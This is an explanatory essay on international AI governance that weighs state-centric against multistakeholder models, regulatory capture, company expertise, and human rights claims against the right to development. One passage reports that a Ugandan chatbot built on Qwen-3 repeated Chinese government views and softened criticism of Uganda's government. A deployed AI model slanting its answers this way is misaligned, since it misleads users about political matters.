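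A California bill that would have kept some models off the market failed, while SB 53, which mostly required companies to publish and follow their own plans, became law. The companies' existing practices made SB 53 easier to accept but also less demanding. Congress could weaken the state laws further by overriding them, although the three proposals described by Transformer would leave stronger state laws in place.

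A law would add the most to the promise to halt. Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, told CGTN that voluntary frameworks "are not enough" and that the US government needs the power to block the release of systems that pose an unacceptable risk to national security. A law can stop competing companies at once, so that none loses ground by halting alone. But an American law would not stop a Chinese company from developing a model and offering it in China, so American developers could still cite Chinese competition as a reason not to halt.

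## The arguments over legitimacy, expertise and rights

People are more likely to accept a law or a pledge if they think whoever made it had the right to do so. Supporters of the state-centric model think that only governments have this right. Supporters of the multistakeholder model reply that governments often know too little about AI to make good rules alone, and that some cannot be trusted with the rights of the people they govern.

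### Who speaks for the public

*More Just and Equitable Global Governance*, a white paper published by China's State Council Information Office in June 2026, is the Chinese government's fullest case for state-led governance. It starts from sovereign equality, the principle in the UN Charter that all countries have the same standing, whatever their size or wealth. The argument is that countries have little reason to trust rules written by a few rich ones, and that rules every country has helped to make would be more widely recognized and have a firmer legal basis. Chinese officials add that the UN has grown from 51 members in 1945 to 193, while developing countries still have too little say in international bodies.

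*Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) quotes a 2024 speech in which ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, said that 118 UN members, mostly in the Global South, were missing from the major AI governance initiatives. The African Union complained the same year that most meetings took place in developed countries, where travel is expensive. Giving each state a vote does not reduce travel costs, but it does give small delegations some power at the meetings they attend.

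Another argument for state authority concerns the power of companies. In *Who governs AI?*, a commentary posted by the Chinese state news site China.org.cn, Ranaraja (2026) warns of "corporate sovereignty", in which a handful of firms decide who may use a model and what safety standards it must meet. Ranaraja, who directs a think tank in Sri Lanka, thinks industry-led oversight bodies would entrench these firms. People in Sri Lanka have no vote over an American company's decision to withdraw a model.

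One objection to the state-centric model is that many governments do not answer to their own citizens. If a government uses AI to monitor a minority, its delegate at an international meeting officially represents both the police and the people they are watching.

Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, told the UN Human Rights Council in February 2026 that no model "can claim to be superior" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Wang Yi Attends the High-Level Segment of the 61st Session*, 2026). He also promised to strengthen "whole-process people's democracy", the Communist Party's term for a system that relies on consultation instead of competitive national elections. This is a weak reply because citizens who think officials have ignored the consultation cannot vote them out. A better reply is that excluding unelected governments would leave well over a billion people with no representative,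 and that nobody elected the heads of AI companies or campaign groups either.

Equality between states also differs from equality between people. Lesotho's vote in WAICO would presumably count as much as Indonesia's, although Indonesia has more than a hundred times as many people. Equal voting protects small countries from large ones, but it does not make the Council a fair sample of world opinion.

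Supporters of the multistakeholder model want people whom governments overlook to be able to speak for themselves. The Freedom Online Coalition, a group of 42 governments at the time, made this case in its *Joint Statement on the Future of the Multistakeholder Approach at the UN* (2024). Its members opposed efforts to centralise AI governance in multilateral bodies, because this could legitimise repression, hold back innovation and restrict free expression. They wanted more participation by women, young people and groups from the Global South, and asked states to include outside experts in their delegations.

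However, an open meeting favours whoever can afford to send staff to every session. Domestic lawmaking has the same problem. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) studied the hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, and found that participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Elected senators ran these hearings, so democratic government control does not by itself produce a balanced list of speakers.

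Advocates of the multistakeholder model accept much of this criticism. ARTICLE 19 (2025), a human rights organisation focused on free speech, said in a joint submission to the ITU with other civil society groups that multistakeholder practice needed strengthening, including within multilateral processes. In its *WSIS+20 Virtual Stakeholder Consultation* (2025) statement, it also asked governments to consider how to deal with market concentration and to ensure that technology companies meet their human rights responsibilities.

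The Freedom Online Coalition wants governments to pay for participants from the Global South, but less money is now available for this kind of work. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) reports that the United States left the coalition at the start of 2026 and that civil society groups funded by the State Department have less capacity. If governments do not pay, companies may be the main groups that can still afford to attend.

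### When influence becomes capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry comes to dominate the officials or legislators meant to oversee it. The economist George Stigler argued that this is the normal result of regulation, because industries obtain rules that mainly benefit themselves. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists three conditions that make capture more likely, all of which apply to AI. The technology changes quickly, so officials depend on companies to explain it. Companies know much more about their products than regulators do. Money and talent are concentrated in a few firms, which can outspend almost anyone else trying to influence the rules.

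For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about industry influence on American AI policy. They treat industry participation as an important part of policymaking, and call it "capture" only when it produces results that are bad for the public. By this definition, a company that persuades a regulator to drop a test has influenced policy, but this may be capture only if the test was useful. Distinguishing capture from other influence therefore requires knowing what a good rule would have looked like, and experts often disagree about that for frontier AI.

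*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) looked for capture in news coverage of four global AI events between 2023 and 2025. It found 249 cases in 100 news stories (Holyrood, *AI companies adopting playbook of 'Big Tobacco and Big Pharma'*). It sorted these using 27 established patterns of corporate capture (University of Edinburgh, *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*) and compared the companies' methods to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries.

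The study is good evidence that companies try to influence AI policy in many ways, but weaker evidence of how often they succeed, because a news story can record a meeting or a public claim without showing what officials would otherwise have done. Journalists are also more likely to cover a dispute with a large company than a dull but useful consultation.

Stigler was writing about regulation by governments, although the capture argument is often made against multistakeholder forums. Excluding companies from votes among states does not stop them from lobbying ministries beforehand, and a ministry that wants its national AI industry to grow may be easy to persuade. China's industry ministry, for example, guides the AIIA and also promotes its member companies. Capture in a closed system would also be harder for outsiders to detect, because they could not compare the companies' requests with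 the final rule.

### What companies' expertise justifies

The case for giving companies a large role is that they know the most about their own models. They see test results first and can change a safeguard in days, faster than a legislature can act. *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (2025) reports the argument that industry is often best placed to respond quickly to new technology and to develop norms that suit it. Governments acknowledge the difficulty of keeping up. ASEAN's guide to AI governance, as quoted by Turobov and colleagues, warns that AI systems are outpacing the tools for monitoring them, and that a system that keeps learning may change how it decides over time. A single inspection before release would miss such changes.

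A company that writes its own rules can choose ones it already meets. It can also describe a commercial preference as a technical necessity, and officials without access to the model may not be able to tell the difference.

Companies can be slow, too. In interviews for *Regulating Reality* (2025), a study of a multistakeholder process on synthetic media (AI-generated or AI-altered images, audio and video), one industry participant was surprised by how hard it was for companies to reach even minimal agreement, and a media executive said that trust between participants took time to build. Most participants, including many policymakers, still thought it worthwhile to work with companies alongside a stronger civil society, and wanted governments to turn voluntary guidelines into regulation. People who agreed to join such a process probably had more faith in it than most, but their experience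 suggests that its main advantage is better information rather than speed.

Officials can get much of this information without giving companies a vote. They can require companies to disclose test results, employ their own evaluators and consult academics, as Britain's AI Security Institute and China's CAICT already do in part. But a company that expects to have no influence may disclose only what the law demands, whereas cooperation can reveal problems that nobody outside the company would have thought to ask about. Expertise is therefore a strong reason to consult companies early and often, but a weak reason to let them set the acceptable level of risk, which is partly a question of values. An engineer who can estimate how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon has no special authority to decide how much of that risk other people should accept.

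### Human rights and the right to development

In 2024, participants at NETmundial+10, a follow-up to the 2014 meeting in São Paulo, called an effective multistakeholder system the best way to build a digital future that respects human rights. ARTICLE 19 argues that state-centric governance weakens scrutiny of governments' human rights records.

Michael Caster, who heads ARTICLE 19's work on China, argued in the CEIAS collection on WAICO in August 2026 that China's version of multilateralism depends on cyber sovereignty and in practice frees governments from the constraints of human rights law. He thinks WAICO could spread this approach without replacing existing forums, by training officials, setting standards and building lasting networks. Its members could then promote what they had learned in more influential bodies. Caster also sees China favouring the state-led parts of the UN system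 over more open ones such as the IGF.

China's policy texts give some support to the argument that state-centric AI governance weakens rights. Yaqiu Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, notes that China's 2025 Action Plan calls for protecting privacy but does not mention freedom of expression or access to information. China also did not sign the Council of Europe's AI convention, which ties AI use to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its domestic rules on generative AI ban content that "incites subversion of state power" or damages the national image.

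Such controls can have effects abroad. Yaqiu Wang cites China Media Project research on a local-language chatbot in Uganda, built on Alibaba's Qwen-3 model. The chatbot repeated the Chinese government's views about China and softened criticism of Uganda's own government. The example is worrying, but anyone can download the model, and Uganda was not among WAICO's first 37 signatories. A country can import these controls without joining any Chinese forum, and a WAICO member can use other models.

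Governments also have their own reasons to restrict speech. In *GNI's intervention at WSIS+20 virtual stakeholder consultation sessions* (2025), the Global Network Initiative links digital sovereignty claims to censorship, blocked content and rules that keep data inside a country. But Basu points out that democracies such as India and Indonesia also increasingly use internet shutdowns and blocking, and attributes the spread of such controls mainly to domestic politics. China's diplomacy may make these practices easier to defend, but it is probably not the main reason governments adopt them.

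Chinese officials reply first that human rights criticism is often a cover for interference. In the same February speech, Wang Yi called non-interference a "golden rule", accused critics of double standards and said that no country was in a position to lecture others. The charge of double standards has some merit. The United States spent years promoting online freedom and then left the coalition that defends it. Neither the United States nor China endorsed the joint declaration at a 2026 summit in Spain on military AI.

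But inconsistent critics can still be right about a particular abuse. If non-interference ruled out all criticism, the Human Rights Council, where Wang was speaking, could do very little of its work.

The second reply is that development is a human right. "To live a happy life is the greatest human right," Wang said, "and development holds the key". In the summer of 2026, China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, delivered a joint statement for 65 countries on using AI to improve accessibility for disabled and older people (China Daily, 2026). A person who cannot read a government website gains a good deal from a tool that reads it aloud in their own language. Western forums that concentrate on catastrophic risks can easily overlook such benefits.

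Some Chinese scholars extend the argument to values. The Henan government's *China's cyber governance stance hailed* (2026) quotes one as saying that making AI follow human values should not mean imposing "a singular ideological template". Many people outside China have a similar worry about models built in California. However, sovereignty gives the choice of values to the national government, which may be just as unwilling to accommodate its own minorities.

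Invoking the right to development does not answer ARTICLE 19's criticism, because the 1986 UN declaration on this right gives it to individuals as well as peoples and treats it as inseparable from civil and political rights. Under the declaration, a government cannot justify restricting a citizen's freedom of speech by providing a better health service. *Framing AI at the UN* (2026), a policy brief from the Centre for Asian Affairs, a Polish university institute, argues that China's emphasis on development at the UN keeps the discussion on vague principles and away from surveillance and binding commitments.

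Rights groups also need state power. ARTICLE 19 wants a ban on AI applications that pose undue risks to fundamental rights, according to CADE's *ARTICLE 19 urges stronger human rights safeguards in WSIS+20 outcome document*. Only governments can impose such a ban, so the group is in effect asking states to regulate companies while letting outsiders challenge both governments and companies.

### The shadow of the state

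Natorski questions an assumption behind all these arguments, that the two models are clearly different. Natorski found governments in control of nearly every process reviewed and argues that all AI diplomacy takes place in the "shadow" of state authority, even when companies sign their own pledge.

An expert group wrote the first draft of the 2021 recommendation on AI ethics by UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. Many others commented on it, but governments then negotiated the text among themselves and decided how much of the experts' work would remain. Russia and Iran tried to obstruct the talks and wanted national governments to keep control over AI rules, while most Western countries wanted more international cooperation.

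In 2024 the General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote, one proposed by the United States and the other by China. The American text invited non-state groups to contribute to regulation and governance. In the Chinese text, their main task was to support states' efforts with technology and money. Civil society groups then complained that even the American resolution "does not reflect a true multistakeholder model". The two texts differ less than the two governments' rhetoric suggests.

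Natorski borrows the image of a shadow from the political scientist Fritz Scharpf, who used it for negotiations in which everyone knows the state could impose a solution. That threat is stronger in some places than in others. A Chinese developer knows its regulator can take a chatbot off the market. An American developer has had less reason to fear a general licensing law since the White House ruled one out, though the US government has other ways to apply pressure. Natorski also leaves open whether companies could build a lasting system of their own at the edge of state control.

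Western and Chinese forums still differ in how openly outsiders can criticise the process. Trade unions and campaigners publicly attacked the Bletchley summit for excluding them, and nobody silenced them. Chinese academics also have some room to criticise. In *From innovation to deployment*, Wu (2025), of Fudan University in Shanghai, defends the 2025 Action Plan but calls its promises of inclusivity state-centric and short on substance. Wu also writes that China's own system gives people lower down few ways to provide feedback. This is frank criticism, but it came from a sympathetic scholar writing in English for a foreign journal. A Chinese group that campaigned at home against state surveillance would take a much greater risk.

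Companies that refuse also face different consequences. Meta declined to sign the EU's code of practice and publicly explained why. It still has to obey the AI Act, but it can argue with the regulator and go to court. Chinese companies can apparently stay out of a voluntary pledge, as Moonshot did in 2024, but public defiance is more dangerous. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Within two weeks the authorities had stopped the stock market launch of Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group. They had real concerns about Ant's lending business, but other executives would almost certainly have noticed the timing.

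This contrast has weakened now that the US government also uses suspension orders and the threat of lost contracts. An American company can still refuse more safely than a Chinese one because it can turn to independent courts and a critical press, but refusal can now hurt a company's business in both countries.

### Governments that decline to choose

Many governments take part in both kinds of forum. Turobov and colleagues studied 327 official documents on AI from ASEAN, the African Union, the G20 and APEC, a Pacific trade forum that includes both the United States and China. They describe ASEAN's approach as "multi-alignment". In 2024 ASEAN agreed to work with the United States on compatible approaches to AI governance, and it also "noted" China's Global AI Governance Initiative, acknowledging the proposal without endorsing it. ASEAN's members want access to both countries' technology and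 fear that taking sides would split the region into incompatible systems.

The latest of these documents dates from 2024, and ASEAN's members have since moved closer to China's institutions. By the end of July 2026, seven of the eleven had signed the WAICO agreement. Thailand had not, but its prime minister spoke at the Shanghai conference the day after the first signing. Thailand also belongs to the G7's Friends Group.

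Governments can work with both sides because the Friends Group requires little of them, while China offers practical help. They can accept Chinese training, for example, without agreeing with China about censorship. At the Shanghai conference, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training and seminar programmes over five years, and promised 30 countries access to an AI weather warning system, according to *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

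The African Union puts more weight on building its own institutions. Turobov and colleagues see its insistence on controlling data as a rational economic response to African countries' fear that foreign companies will use African data to build products and keep most of the profit. Choosing between American and Chinese suppliers would not solve that problem.

Basu finds that developing countries are wary of ideological disputes and have not fully accepted China's vision, even where they use its products. Many are open to a strong role for the state but also value human rights safeguards. Basu argues that these countries should not have to choose between Chinese expansion and an unpredictable United States.

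A government's bargaining power partly determines how long it can avoid choosing a side. ASEAN is too large a market for either side to ignore, so its members can take useful offers from both. A small country that depends on a single supplier has much less freedom to do this, whichever declarations it signs.
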